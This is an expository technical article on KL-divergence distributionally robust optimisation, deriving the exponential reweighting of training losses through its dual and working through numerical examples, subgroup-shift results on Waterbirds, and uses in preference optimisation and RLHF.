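# KL-divergence distributionally robust optimisation and the exponential reweighting of training losses

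## Minimising the worst expected loss over distributions close to the data

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a way of making decisions or training statistical models when the distribution of future data is not known exactly. The modeller chooses a set of plausible distributions, then picks the decision or model whose worst expected loss over that set is smallest. In one much-studied version, the set contains every distribution whose Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the training data is within a fixed limit. KL divergence is a standard information-theoretic measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Control engineers, economists and operations researchers worked on this version before machine-learning researchers did.

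### Average-loss training and the minority it can hide

Training starts from n examples and a model with adjustable parameters θ. A loss function turns the model's performance on example i into a number l_i, the per-example loss, which is larger the worse the model does. Classifiers commonly use the cross-entropy loss: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 on the correct label costs 0.105, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.605. Ordinary training looks for the θ that makes the average as small as possible:

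minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ l_i(θ)

Average-loss training, which statisticians call empirical risk minimisation, minimises the expected loss under the empirical distribution P. This distribution gives each of the n training examples probability 1/n. Other distributions over the same examples can give different expected losses.

Using P assumes that a model will be used on data similar to its training data. This assumption often fails, and the mismatch is called distribution shift. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, focus on subpopulation shift, in which the proportions of groups in the population change between training and test. A model that does badly on a rare group can have a low average loss in training, but its average loss rises as the group becomes more common.

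In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds image dataset by combining photographs of birds with backgrounds of land or water, and trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) lists the training counts: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of these images.

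Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, a standard image network, on the average loss, with a strong penalty on large parameters that stopped it from fitting the training set perfectly. Its accuracy on the training images was 97.6% overall and 35.7% in the worst group. On test images, the figures were 95.7% and 21.3%. The worst group has only 56 training images, so the network's 36 mistakes there lower overall training accuracy by just three quarters of a percentage point. Average loss, like average accuracy, gives this group only 1.2% of the weight because it makes up 1.2% of the training data.

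The failure was avoidable. With the same network and the same penalty, but training on the loss of whichever group was doing worst, they reached 84.6% in the worst group on test images and 96.6% overall. (Under the network's default penalty, which is far weaker, average-loss training fits every training image. The gap then opens only on test images, at 97.3% against 60.0%, and the training labels it gets right give no hint of it.)

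The same pattern appears outside purpose-built datasets. *CIFA* (2026), an audit of face-analysis models, reports that a ResNet-50 is 92.34% accurate overall on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, but 65.91% accurate on the worst subgroup.

### The minimax problem

Training on the worst group requires somebody to name the groups in advance and to label every example. DRO in its general form replaces the list of groups with an ambiguity set, the collection of distributions Q that the modeller treats as possible. Training then means solving a minimax problem:

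minimise over θ the maximum over Q in the ambiguity set of E_Q[l(θ)]

When Q puts probability q_i on training example i, the expected loss E_Q[l(θ)] is Σ q_i l_i(θ). The problem can be viewed as a game in which the modeller picks θ, and then an imaginary adversary picks the distribution in the set with the highest expected loss for that θ. The modeller therefore wants the θ that makes this worst expected loss as small as possible.

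The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) places the problem between two older approaches, stochastic programming and robust optimisation. Stochastic programming assumes that the distribution is known exactly. Robust optimisation uses no probabilities and optimises for the worst outcome, which can make its solutions too cautious to be useful. Both are extreme cases of the same formula. If the ambiguity set contains only P, the adversary has no choice and the problem reduces to minimising the average loss. If it contains every distribution over the training examples, the adversary puts all the probability on the example with the highest loss.

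If four training examples have losses 0, 1, 2 and 3, their average loss is 1.5. An unrestricted adversary can raise the expected loss to 3 by putting all the weight on the last example. A milder reweighting, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, gives an expected loss of 2.

Suppose a second model has a loss of 1.9 on each of the four examples. Average-loss training selects the first model, whose average loss is 1.5. But if the adversary can use the milder weights, the first model's worst-case loss is at least 2.0, while the second model's is still 1.9 because reweighting equal losses doesn't change their average. The minimax problem therefore selects the second model, even though it has a higher average loss on the original data. Whether this is sensible depends on whether those weights describe a distribution that could occur, so the choice of ambiguity set matters a great deal.

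Early work on DRO mostly defined the set of distributions by moments, such as the mean and variance of the uncertain quantity. Kuhn and colleagues point out that very different distributions can share the same moments, so such a set always includes some that ample data would rule out. A set of distributions close to the observed data avoids this problem, and the modeller can shrink it until it contains only the empirical distribution.

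### KL divergence and its direction

Closeness needs a definition. For a distribution Q over the n training examples, the KL divergence from the empirical distribution is

D(Q‖P) = Σ q_i log(q_i / p_i) = Σ q_i log(n q_i)

which is the expected value, under Q, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Logarithms are natural throughout. The divergence is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise. The KL ball of radius ρ is the set of all Q with D(Q‖P) at most ρ. For the weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the divergence from uniform weights is 0.106, so a ball of radius 0.106 is already large enough to reverse the choice between the two models above.

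KL divergence is not symmetric. Swapping the two distributions in that example changes the value only slightly, to D(P‖Q) = 0.122, but the gap can be infinite. If Q instead puts half its probability on each of the last two examples and none on the first two, D(Q‖P) is log 2, about 0.693, while D(P‖Q) is infinite because P gives the first two examples positive probability. Kuhn and colleagues therefore treat the two directions as two separate ambiguity sets.

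When Q is the first argument of the divergence, as in the definition above, the adversary can drop an example but cannot add one. An outcome with zero probability in the data and positive probability under Q would make the ratio inside the logarithm infinite. When P is the first argument, the adversary must give every observed example some weight but can put some probability on outcomes that never occurred in the data.

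Because Q comes first in the divergence, the adversary can only reweight the training examples and cannot add kinds of cases that are missing from the data. Jo and colleagues remark that such sets "can only reweight the observed training samples", and partly for this reason they chose a different distance for the shifts inside each group.

### How much a given radius allows

A radius such as 0.106 or 0.693 is easier to interpret as the fraction of the data it lets the adversary discard. Suppose the adversary keeps a fraction κ of the examples and spreads the probability evenly over them. This multiplies the probability of each kept example by 1/κ, so the log ratio is log(1/κ) for all of them, and its expected value, D(Q‖P), is also log(1/κ). The adversary therefore needs a radius of 0.693 to discard half the data. More generally, a radius ρ allows even weights on as little as a fraction exp(−ρ)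 of the examples.

| Fraction of the data kept | Radius needed, log(1/κ) |
|---|---|
| All of it | 0 |
| One half | 0.693 |
| One quarter | 1.386 |
| One tenth | 2.303 |
| 56 of 4,795 (waterbirds on land) | 4.45 |
| 1 of 4,795 | 8.48 |

The last row also marks an upper limit. No distribution over n examples has a KL divergence above log n from uniform weights, so raising the radius past log n gives the adversary no more distributions to choose from. With four examples, the limit is log 4, or about 1.386.

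In the four-example case, a radius of 0.693 lets the adversary put equal weight on the losses 2 and 3 and none on the others, for an expected loss of 2.5. Equal weights on a subset help gauge the size of a radius, but weights proportional to an exponential of each loss give a higher expected loss within the same radius.

The calculation also shows that the worst expected loss over the ball of radius log(1/κ) is an upper bound on the average loss of every subset with at least a fraction κ of the training data, because equal weights on that subset lie inside the ball. The bound holds even if nobody has named the subset or labelled its members, which is the main advantage of a KL ball over a list of groups. On Waterbirds, a radius of 4.45 would be enough to cover the 56 neglected images.

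It would also cover every other set of 56 images, including the 56 on which the model does worst for whatever reason, such as a wrong label. Sagawa and colleagues noted that divergence balls in general protect against many kinds of shift, but that the resulting models may be too pessimistic because the balls include distributions that will never arise. They therefore used prior knowledge to define groups. Their objection seems right, and it matters more as the minority gets smaller, because a radius large enough to reach a small group also admits many more subsets that no one has reason to care about.

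### Preference pairs as training examples

The same reweighting applies to any kind of example that has a loss. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training language models on human preferences, an example is a prompt with two answers, one of which a judge preferred. Training starts from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model itself. Each answer has a log-ratio, which is the logarithm of its probability under the current model minus the logarithm of its probability under the reference model. The margin m is the preferred answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's, multiplied by a positive constant β. The per-example loss is log(1 + exp(−m)). When the model equals its reference, both log-ratios are zero, so m = 0 and every pair has the same loss, log 2 (about 0.693). The radius for keeping half the data is also log 2, but this is a coincidence. A margin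 of 2 gives a loss of 0.127, and a margin of −2 gives 2.127. An adversary therefore gains nothing by reweighting the pairs at the start of training, and the losses spread out only as the model moves away from its reference. The constant β scales the margin inside each loss and does not control how the adversary weights one pair against another.

### Where the idea came from

Kuhn and colleagues trace DRO as a whole to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Restricting the distributions by KL divergence has a separate origin in control engineering, where the divergence is usually called relative entropy. In *Minimax optimal control of stochastic uncertain systems with relative entropy constraints*, Petersen, James and Dupuis (2000) designed controllers for systems whose random noise might depart from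 its assumed distribution, using relative entropy to limit the departure.

Economists use the same method to model decision makers who doubt their own model of the economy. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004) give the decision maker one approximating model and add a "malevolent" second agent who distorts its probabilities. One version of their game caps the relative entropy of the distortion, while another penalises the second agent in proportion to it. They show that the two versions are closely linked, so a modeller can solve the easier one and use the clearer one to interpret the result.

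Calafiore's *Ambiguous risk measures and optimal robust portfolios* (2008) brought the KL ball to finance. An investor estimates a distribution of returns over finitely many outcomes, assumes that the true distribution lies within a given KL divergence of the estimate, and picks the portfolio with the best worst case. Kuhn and colleagues credit later authors with introducing neighbourhoods of a reference distribution, but that dating seems a little late given Calafiore's paper and the work in control.

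One of those later works, *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities* by Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues, covers a family of divergences that includes KL. It reformulates the robust problem as a single optimisation problem that standard methods can solve, whereas Calafiore's method required solving one problem nested inside another. The paper came out as a discussion paper in 2011, and Ben-Tal and colleagues published the final version in *Management Science* in 2013.

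They also gave the radius a statistical interpretation. If an analyst estimates the probabilities of m categories from N independent observations, the KL ball of radius χ²/(2N) is approximately a confidence set for the true probabilities, where χ² is the relevant quantile of the chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. For four categories, 100 observations and 95% confidence, the radius is 0.039, about enough for the adversary to drop 4% of the data. Covering the 56 waterbirds required a radius of 4.45, more than a hundred times as large. The radii differ because a confidence set allows only for sampling error in a fixed population, whereas protecting a small minority means preparing for a change in the population's make-up.

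In *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Hu and Hong extended the theory to continuous and unbounded quantities and found a closed expression for the worst expected loss the adversary can produce, which turns the minimax problem into a single minimisation. They noted that this worst expected loss is infinite, however small the radius, if the losses have a heavy right tail under the reference distribution, meaning that very large values are not rare enough. This cannot happen with a finite training set whose losses are finite. They also warned that there may be no practical guideline for choosing the radius, a problem that applies to training sets too.

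## How the worst case reduces to exponential weights

The worst expected loss over a KL ball has an exact formula, and for a finite training set the derivation needs little more than Lagrange multipliers. Suppose for now that the parameters θ do not change, so that the n losses are just numbers. The adversary's problem is to choose probabilities q_1, …, q_n that

maximise Σ q_i l_i subject to Σ q_i log(n q_i) ≤ ρ and Σ q_i = 1

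with no q_i below zero.

### Solving for the weights

A Lagrange multiplier turns a constraint into a price. The adversary may exceed the divergence limit, but pays λ for each unit of excess and earns λ for each unit left unused. A second multiplier, μ, does the same for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. The resulting function is the Lagrangian:

L(q, λ, μ) = Σ q_i l_i − λ(Σ q_i log(n q_i) − ρ) − μ(Σ q_i − 1)

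The multiplier λ cannot be negative, while μ can have either sign. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns language models that learn from their own majority answers, starts from the same two multipliers, written β and α.

The derivative of L with respect to a single q_i is

l_i − λ(log(n q_i) + 1) − μ

Setting it to zero and solving for q_i gives

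n q_i = exp(l_i/λ) · exp(−μ/λ − 1)

The last factor is the same for every example, so μ only rescales the weights. Choosing it so that they sum to one gives the exponential weights:

q_i = exp(l_i/λ) / Σ_j exp(l_j/λ)

These weights are the softmax of the losses divided by λ. The ratio of two examples' weights is exp((l_i − l_j)/λ), so adding the same constant to every loss leaves the weights unchanged.

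For positive λ the Lagrangian is concave in the q_i, so this stationary point is a maximum. The constraint q_i ≥ 0 never binds, because the term −λ log(n q_i) in the derivative grows without limit as q_i approaches zero, so giving a small enough probability to an example that had none always increases the Lagrangian. The worst-case distribution therefore gives every example positive probability when λ is positive, even though the ball contains distributions that drop some. Hu and Hong find the same for continuous distributions, and contrast it with the many results in robust optimisation where the worst-case distribution is concentrated on a finite set of values.

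If the reference distribution gives example i a probability p_i other than 1/n, the same steps lead to weights proportional to p_i exp(l_i/λ). Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026) use this version in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* to train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They cut each response into spans and treat each span as an example. Their reference distribution gives every response the same total probability, divided evenly among its spans, so a response with more spans does not start with more weight.

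### Substituting back

Write M(λ) for the average of the exponentials, (1/n) Σ exp(l_i/λ), and Q_λ for the exponential weights at temperature λ. Taking the logarithm of the weights gives log(n q_i) = l_i/λ − log M(λ). The expected value of the left side under Q_λ is the KL divergence, so

D(Q_λ‖P) = E_{Q_λ}[l]/λ − log M(λ)

Multiplying by λ and rearranging shows that the expected loss minus λ times the divergence equals λ log M(λ). The Lagrangian also contains the term λρ, so its maximum over the weights is

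g(λ) = λρ + λ log((1/n) Σ exp(l_i/λ))

At λ = 0, g takes its limiting value, the largest loss. The dual problem is to minimise g over λ ≥ 0. It replaces a search over n probabilities with a search over one number, and its minimum equals the worst expected loss. Hu and Hong's Theorem 1 gives this one-dimensional problem for general distributions, with α in place of λ and η in place of ρ.

KL divergence is convenient here because μ drops out by hand. Kuhn and colleagues give a dual for a whole family of divergences, and it minimises over both multipliers. In the KL case, with their normalising multiplier called ν, the function to minimise is

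ν + λρ + λ((1/n) Σ exp((l_i − ν)/λ) − 1)

The best ν is λ log M(λ), and substituting it gives g(λ). Kocuk (2020), in *Conic Reformulations for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization and Applications*, keeps both multipliers instead. That form suits commercial solvers for conic programs, a class of convex problems. He applies it to ordering stock and choosing where to open facilities.

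### Four losses at temperature one

At λ = 1, each of the losses 0, 1, 2 and 3 from the previous section gets a weight equal to its exponential divided by the sum of all four exponentials.

| Loss l_i | exp(l_i) | Weight q_i | q_i l_i | q_i log(4 q_i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.000 | −0.066 |
| 1 | 2.718 | 0.087 | 0.087 | −0.092 |
| 2 | 7.389 | 0.237 | 0.474 | −0.013 |
| 3 | 20.086 | 0.644 | 1.932 | 0.609 |
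| Total | 31.193 | 1.000 | 2.493 | 0.439 |

(The last column adds up to 0.438 as printed because of rounding.)

The weights have a divergence of 0.439 from uniform and an expected loss of 2.493. For the dual, the average exponentiated loss is 31.193/4 = 7.798, and its logarithm is 2.054. With a radius of 0.439, g(1) = 0.439 + 2.054 = 2.493, which matches the expected loss under the weights, so no other distribution within that radius has a higher expected loss.

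The exact formula also shows how far two weightings from the previous section fall short of the worst case. At a radius of 0.693, equal weights on the two worst examples gave an expected loss of 2.5, while exponential weights of about 0.01, 0.04, 0.18 and 0.77 have the same divergence and give 2.70. At a radius of 0.106, the weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 gave 2.00, only slightly below the true worst case of 2.01.

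The switch to the rival model, whose loss is 1.9 on every example, comes at a radius of about 0.065, well below 0.106.

### Why no gap remains

For any λ, the dual function gives an upper bound on what the adversary can achieve. In some optimisation problems even the lowest such bound stays above the true maximum, and the difference is called a duality gap. An identity shows that there is no gap here. For any distribution Q over the examples and any positive λ,

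E_Q[l] = λ log M(λ) + λ D(Q‖P) − λ D(Q‖Q_λ)

Expanding the last divergence using the formula for log(n q_i) under the exponential weights verifies the identity. A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping the last term cannot lower the right side. Every Q in the ball has D(Q‖P) at most ρ, so the expected loss under Q is at most λ log M(λ) + λρ, which is g(λ).

The bound is exact when Q equals Q_λ and the divergence of Q_λ from P is ρ. If a temperature λ satisfies the second condition, it minimises the dual, and Q_λ is the only distribution that reaches the adversary's maximum.

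Convex duality also gives a general reason to expect this. The adversary maximises a linear function over a convex set. If ρ is positive, P itself lies strictly inside the divergence limit, because its divergence is zero. A convex problem with such a point has no duality gap if its optimal value is finite. Kocuk proves the finite-sample case along these lines, using the largest loss to bound the optimal value.

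Kuhn and colleagues prove the result for the wider family of divergences, provided the radius is positive. They credit Ben-Tal and colleagues with a similar result for discrete reference distributions and Shapiro, in 2017, with the extension to general ones. Hu and Hong instead exhibit a saddle point, a pair of weights and temperature λ where the weights maximise the Lagrangian at that temperature and the temperature minimises it at those weights. When the temperature is positive, the weights use up the divergence allowance exactly. The term that λ multiplies in the Lagrangian is then zero, so changing λ alone does not change the Lagrangian's value.

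At a radius of exactly zero, P is the only distribution in the ball, and it satisfies the KL constraint with no slack. The dual still has the right value, but only in the limit as λ grows. Unless all the losses are equal, λ log M(λ) falls towards the average loss without reaching it at any finite λ.

### How the radius fixes the temperature

The derivative of the dual function has a simple form:

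g′(λ) = ρ − D(Q_λ‖P)

To see this, differentiate λ log M(λ), which gives log M(λ) − E_{Q_λ}[l]/λ, or minus the divergence of the exponential weights. If that divergence is below ρ, the slope is positive and a lower temperature improves the bound. If it is above ρ, the temperature should rise. At a minimum with positive λ, the two are equal, so the radius fixes the temperature through

D(Q_λ‖P) = ρ

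With ρ = 0.439 and the four losses above, g is 2.599 at λ = 0.5, 2.493 at λ = 1 and 2.680 at λ = 2. All three are upper bounds on the worst expected loss, so a badly chosen temperature loosens the bound without invalidating it.

Unless all the losses are equal, only one temperature can satisfy the condition. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026), on reinforcement learning in environments whose behaviour is uncertain, gives the rate at which the divergence changes. In terms of the inverse temperature b = 1/λ, it is

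dD/db = b · Var(l)

where the variance is that of the losses under the exponential weights. (The paper uses weights proportional to exp(−bh) because its adversary wants h to be low. The variance is the same either way.) The proof takes one line. Write D = b E[l] − log M and differentiate. The derivative of log M with respect to b is E[l], the derivative of E[l] is Var(l), and the two E[l] terms cancel.

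The rate is positive whenever the losses differ, so the divergence rises as the temperature falls. At λ = 1, the weighted variance of the four losses is 0.617. Raising b from 1 to 1.1 should therefore add about 0.06 to the divergence. Calculated directly, the divergence rises from 0.439 to 0.500.

Most loss distributions need a numerical search for λ, but Hu and Hong solve one case by hand. Suppose the loss has a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The logarithm of the average exponential is then m/λ + s²/(2λ²), and the dual function becomes

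g(λ) = m + s²/(2λ) + λρ

For normally distributed losses with mean m and standard deviation s, the dual objective reaches its minimum, m + s√(2ρ), at λ = s/√(2ρ). Although the adversary may choose non-normal distributions, the worst case is also normal, with the same standard deviation and a mean that is higher by s√(2ρ).

### When the temperature is zero

For a large enough radius, no positive temperature satisfies D(Q_λ‖P) = ρ. As λ approaches zero, the exponential weights concentrate on the examples with the highest loss, spread evenly over any ties. Let κ be the fraction of the data with that loss. The limiting weights have a divergence of log(1/κ) from P, so the slope of g approaches ρ − log(1/κ). If ρ is at least log(1/κ), g increases for all λ > 0 and has its minimum at λ = 0.

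Hu and Hong's Proposition 2 shows that the optimal temperature is zero if and only if the loss has a finite maximum, the loss equals that maximum with positive probability κ, and log κ + ρ ≥ 0. The first two requirements always hold for a finite training set with finite losses. When the third also holds, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst examples, and the worst expected loss is the largest loss.

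If a single example has the largest loss, κ = 1/n and the condition becomes ρ ≥ log n, which is the upper limit on useful radii from the previous section. Kocuk derives this limit by showing that the divergence is convex in Q, so it is largest when all the probability is on one example.

Ties for the largest loss lower the radius at which the optimal temperature reaches zero. The model with a loss of 1.9 on every example has κ = 1, so its optimal temperature is zero at every positive radius. Its dual function is λρ + 1.9, which is smallest at λ = 0. The same is true at the start of direct preference optimisation, when all the losses are equal.

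A loss that is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one produces many ties. The Waterbirds network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on average loss was wrong on 2.4% of its training images. For that loss κ = 0.024, and the temperature is zero at any radius above log(1/0.024), or 3.73. At the radius of 4.45 that covers the 56 waterbirds on land, the worst-case error rate would therefore be 100%. Any other network with at least 56 mistakes on the training images would get the same score. Cross-entropy avoids this in practice because two images rarely have exactly the same loss.

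### A penalty in place of a limit

The modeller can also drop the limit on divergence and charge the adversary a fixed price λ for each unit. The identity used to rule out a duality gap already contains the solution. For a given λ, the expected loss minus λ D(Q‖P) is largest when Q = Q_λ, and so

λ log((1/n) Σ exp(l_i/λ)) = max over Q of {E_Q[l] − λ D(Q‖P)}

where Q now ranges over all distributions on the examples. This is the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which is usually written for arbitrary numbers f_i:

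log((1/n) Σ exp(f_i)) = max over Q of {Σ q_i f_i − D(Q‖P)}

Putting f_i = l_i/λ and multiplying by λ gives the version for losses. Kuhn and colleagues credit the formula to a 1983 paper by Donsker and Varadhan and state it the other way round, with the divergence as the maximum:

D(Q‖P) = sup over f of {E_Q[f] − log E_P[exp(f)]}

In this form, the divergence measures how far the expected value of f under Q can exceed the logarithm of the average of e^f under P, over all choices of f. The functions on the left sides of the two statements are convex conjugates of each other.

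Limiting the KL divergence and penalising it lead to the same family of weights, which explains the close link Hansen and colleagues found between the two versions of their game. The constrained form fixes the radius ρ, and the losses then determine λ. The penalised form fixes λ, and the divergence of the resulting weights is the implied radius. The two forms match only for the current losses, because the implied radius at a given λ changes when the losses change.

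At λ = 1, the penalised value for the four losses is 2.054, and the expected loss under the same weights is 2.493. The difference of 0.439 is the penalty, so reporting 2.054 as a worst-case expected loss would understate it.

Some papers regularise the adversary's weights with their entropy, −Σ q_i log q_i, which is highest for uniform weights. Entropy equals log n minus the divergence from uniform, so using it leaves the worst-case weights unchanged and raises the value by λ log n. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies this form to groups of data instead of single examples. Its Lemma 4.1 shows that the entropy version is at least the largest group loss and at most λ log B above it, where B is the number of groups. If the four losses belonged to four groups, the entropy version at λ = 1 would be 2.054 + 1.386 = 3.440, between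 the largest loss of 3 and the upper limit of 4.386.

### Training on the robust loss

The parameters θ can now vary again. Replacing the adversary's maximum with its dual leaves a single minimisation:

minimise over θ and λ ≥ 0: λρ + λ log((1/n) Σ exp(l_i(θ)/λ))

This is Hu and Hong's Theorem 4. It adds just one variable to ordinary training, however many examples there are.

If every loss is convex in θ, the dual function is jointly convex in θ and λ. For any fixed weights, the Lagrangian is a weighted average of convex functions of θ plus a term linear in λ, so it is jointly convex. The dual function is the maximum of these Lagrangians over all weights, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. Logistic regression meets this condition, so any local minimum of its robust problem is global.

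The losses of a neural network are not convex in its parameters, so training may settle in a poor local minimum, as it may when minimising average loss. The reformulation is still exact. For each θ, the adversary's problem is convex in the weights and the dual is convex in λ, whatever the losses are.

Training also needs a gradient. Differentiating the objective with respect to θ at a given positive λ brings down a factor 1/λ from each exponential, which cancels the λ in front and leaves

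Σ q_i ∇l_i(θ), with q_i = exp(l_i/λ) / Σ_j exp(l_j/λ)

The gradient of the robust loss is therefore the weighted sum of the examples' gradients. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* has the same result for groups, where giving more weight to groups with high losses amounts to a gradient step on a smooth approximation of the largest group loss.

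With a fixed radius, the best λ also depends on θ, but this dependence adds no term to the gradient with respect to θ. At the best λ, the derivative of the objective with respect to λ is zero, so a small change in λ has no first-order effect. This result is called the envelope theorem. The same reasoning applies to the weights. When θ changes, the weights change by small amounts dq_i, which would add Σ l_i dq_i to the expected loss. Under the exponential weights, l_i equals λ log(n q_i) plus a constant, and the dq_i sum to zero, so the extra term is λ times the change in divergence. This change is zero because a fixed radius holds the divergence at ρ.

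An implementation computes the weights and then treats them as constants during differentiation. The algorithm of Jin and colleagues finds the temperature that minimises the dual for the current losses, computes the weights, and passes the weighted loss to the usual update.

Differentiating the expected loss Σ q_i l_i through the weights at a fixed temperature gives the wrong gradient. For the four losses at λ = 1, if a parameter raises only the largest loss, at a rate of one, the correct gradient is that example's weight, 0.644. As a check, increasing the loss from 3 to 3.01 raises the penalised value by 0.00645. Differentiating the expected loss while the weights change and λ stays at 1 gives 0.971. The extra 0.327 comes from the rise in the weight, which the penalty for the additional divergence would have cancelled exactly.

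The envelope theorem applies only at the current θ. It lets a program ignore how λ changes with θ when computing one gradient, but after θ changes, a fixed radius generally requires a new temperature. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* instead treats the temperature as independent of θ, holds it fixed during the update, and calls this an approximation.

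The gradient formula also fails to give a unique answer when λ = 0 and several examples tie for the largest loss. In the extreme case, at the start of direct preference optimisation, all pairs have the same loss, so every distribution in the ball is a worst case and the robust loss generally has a kink. A small step in θ breaks the tie, and the direction of the step determines which pairs gain weight. The penalised form, with λ held above zero, has no kink. Its weights are uniform at the start, so the first gradient is the same as in ordinary training.

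## What the temperature means and how to set it

The temperature λ divides the loss, so it has the same units as the loss. If one example's loss exceeds another's by λ, its weight is e (about 2.72) times as large. A loss gap of 1 therefore multiplies the weight by 2.72 at λ = 1 and by 7.39 at λ = 0.5. Whether a temperature is high or low depends on the size of the gaps between the losses.

### The price of divergence

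The temperature λ is the adversary's penalty per unit of divergence, and it is also the rate at which the worst expected loss rises with the radius ρ. The dual function depends on ρ directly only through the term λρ, whose derivative with respect to ρ is λ. The optimal λ also changes with ρ, but by the envelope theorem this change has no first-order effect on the worst expected loss. For the losses 0, 1, 2 and 3, the temperature is 1 at a radius of 0.439, so raising the radius to 0.449 would raise the worst expected loss by about 0.01.

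| λ | Weight on the loss of 3 | Implied radius | Expected loss under the weights | Penalised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.289 | 0.006 | 1.625 | 1.562 |
| 2 | 0.455 | 0.141 | 2.085 | 1.802 |
| 1 | 0.644 | 0.439 | 2.493 | 2.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.865 | 0.931 | 2.845 | 2.379 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.386 | 3.000 | 2.861 |

Each extra unit of radius raises the worst-case expected loss by less than the one before. Lowering λ from 2 to 1 adds 0.298 to the radius and 0.408 to the loss, or 1.37 per unit of radius. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 adds 0.72 per unit. Past a radius of log 4, the loss stops rising and λ is zero.

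At high temperatures each weight approaches 1/n, and the last two columns both approach the average loss, 1.5. As λ approaches 0, both columns approach the largest loss, 3. The penalised value approaches it more slowly because it subtracts the product of λ and the implied radius, and that product is still 0.139 at λ = 0.1.

### Fixed radius against fixed temperature

For a single set of losses, it makes no difference whether the modeller specifies λ = 2 or a radius of 0.141. The choice matters once training changes the losses. The weights depend only on l_i/λ, so halving every loss at λ = 1 has the same effect on them as raising λ to 2.

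| Losses | Implied radius at λ = 1 | Temperature that keeps the radius at 0.439 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.439 | 1 |
| 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 0.141 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 0.038 | 0.25 |

If the temperature λ stays at 1 while all of a model's losses fall to a quarter of their starting values, the adversary's radius shrinks to less than a tenth of its original size. Lowering the temperature in proportion to the losses keeps the radius fixed.

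This difference has a counterpart in finance, where a risk measure assigns a single number to an uncertain loss. Kuhn and colleagues describe a direct link between worst-case expectations over a set of distributions and coherent risk measures, which satisfy certain axioms, including that halving every loss halves the risk. The constrained form obeys this axiom, but the penalised form doesn't, since at λ = 1 halving the four losses takes its value from 2.054 to 0.901, which is less than half.

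Real training rarely shrinks every loss by the same factor. If a model learns the easy examples but makes no progress on the hardest one, the losses might go from 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 0, 0, 0 and 3. The average halves, but at λ = 1 the implied radius rises from 0.439 to 0.857. A fixed temperature gives less robustness as the gaps between losses close, but a falling average alone does not show that the gaps have closed.

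There is still a case for fixing the temperature, because a fixed radius can weight examples very differently even when the model does almost equally well on them. With a radius of 0.439, losses of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 put 64% of the weight on the last example, whereas a fixed λ of 1 would weight all four almost equally. But a fixed radius is the more natural choice if the worry is that the population will change, because the size of that change doesn't depend on how far training has progressed.

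The two forms can also select different models. The rival model, with its loss of 1.9 on every example, has a penalised value of 1.9 at any temperature. At λ = 2 the first model's penalised value is 1.802, so the penalised form selects the first model. The first model's implied radius at that temperature is 0.141. In the constrained form with that radius, the first model's worst expected loss is 2.085, so the constrained form selects the rival. The penalised form switches to the rival only when λ falls below about 1.47, where the first model's implied radius is 0.24, whereas the constrained form switches at a radius of 0.065.

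A solution of the constrained form also solves the penalised form at the right temperature. Suppose the constrained form has its minimum at parameters θ* and a positive temperature λ*. This pair minimises the dual function over both variables, so θ* also minimises it with λ fixed at λ*. The term λρ is then constant, so θ* solves the penalised form at that temperature too. However, finding λ* requires solving the constrained problem.

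The converse needs the losses to be convex in θ. If they are, every solution of the penalised form with a positive implied radius also solves the constrained form at that radius. The match failed above because choosing between two separate models is not a convex problem, and it can fail for neural networks for the same reason.

### Small radii penalise the spread of the losses

When λ is large compared with the gaps between losses, a short expansion replaces the exponentials. Let m be the average loss and s² the variance of the losses. Expanding the logarithm of the average exponential to second order gives

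log M(λ) ≈ m/λ + s²/(2λ²)

and multiplying by λ gives the penalised value, m + s²/(2λ). At λ = 2 this is 1.8125 for the four losses, against an exact 1.802. Adding λρ gives an approximate dual function:

g(λ) ≈ m + s²/(2λ) + λρ

The dual function that Hu and Hong minimised for normally distributed losses has exactly this form, so for other losses their solution carries over as an approximation at small radii:

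λ ≈ √(s²/(2ρ)), worst expected loss ≈ m + √(2ρs²)

Rearranging the first formula gives an implied radius of about s²/(2λ²). If the standard deviation of the losses falls tenfold during training and λ stays fixed, the implied radius falls about a hundredfold.

The four losses have a variance of 1.25, which gives these results:

| Radius | Exact worst expected loss | Approximation | Exact λ | Approximate λ |
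|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.141 | 2.085 | 2.094 | 2 | 2.10 |
| 0.439 | 2.493 | 2.547 | 1 | 1.19 |
| 0.931 | 2.845 | 3.026 | 0.5 | 0.82 |

The first row is close. The last approximation is above the largest loss, so no distribution over these examples could produce it.

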